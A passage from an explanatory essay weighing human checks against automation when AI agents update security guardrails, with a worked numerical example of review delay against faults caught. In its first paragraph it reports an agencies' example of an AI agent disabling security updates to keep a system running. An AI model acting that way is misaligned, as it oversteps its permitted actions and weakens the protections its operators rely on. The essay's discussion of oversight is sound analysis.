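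The third view is that people should keep whole stages. Among official bodies, the six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, come closest to supporting it. They say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Releasing or deleting a safeguard is hardly low-risk or non-sensitive, so a company that followed this strictly would leave deployment and retirement to people. One of the agencies' examples is an AI agent that has to keep a system running, so it disables security updates to avoid restarts. People who do a stage themselves also keep the skills and knowledge to notice problems, which people who only approve summaries may lose.

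The guidance isn't entirely consistent on this. It also recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", according to Cybersecurity Dive, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The Australian agency helped write the May guidance and recommended it again in July, so the agency may see the third view as a starting point and the second as the next step.

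All three groups could accept the same principle, that a human check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than its delay causes. They differ on how the numbers turn out. Suppose five attacks an hour succeed until a guardrail update goes live, so a two-hour check costs ten successful attacks. Suppose also that one update in 50 has a fault that the automatic tests miss, and that such a fault lets through 1,000 attacks before anyone finds it. A reviewer who catches half of these faults prevents ten attacks per update on average:

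1/50 × 1/2 × 1,000 = 10

The check then prevents as many attacks as its delay lets through. If the reviewer catches only one fault in ten, the check prevents two attacks and its delay lets through ten, which favours full automation. If faults stay hidden long enough to let through 10,000 attacks, a reviewer who catches half of them prevents 100. If people catch far more faults when they do the work themselves than when they approve an agent's work, having them do the whole stage could be worth a much longer delay.

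Part of the disagreement is about how fast attackers are. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attacks were automatic before AI and can be stopped without it. By his account, WannaCry spread by itself to millions of systems years before today's models. He wrote this in September, two months before Google confirmed that attackers had automated every step from a published patch to an attack. That case weakens any claim that AI has changed little, but it doesn't show that a two-hour check is too slow, since most organisations take weeks to install a patch.

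The other part is about how many faults a human reviewer catches and how long the missed ones stay hidden. Sangfor has published the most detailed results for a guardrail that AI agents update. They include the hours people spend on each threat but not the number of bad updates this work prevented.
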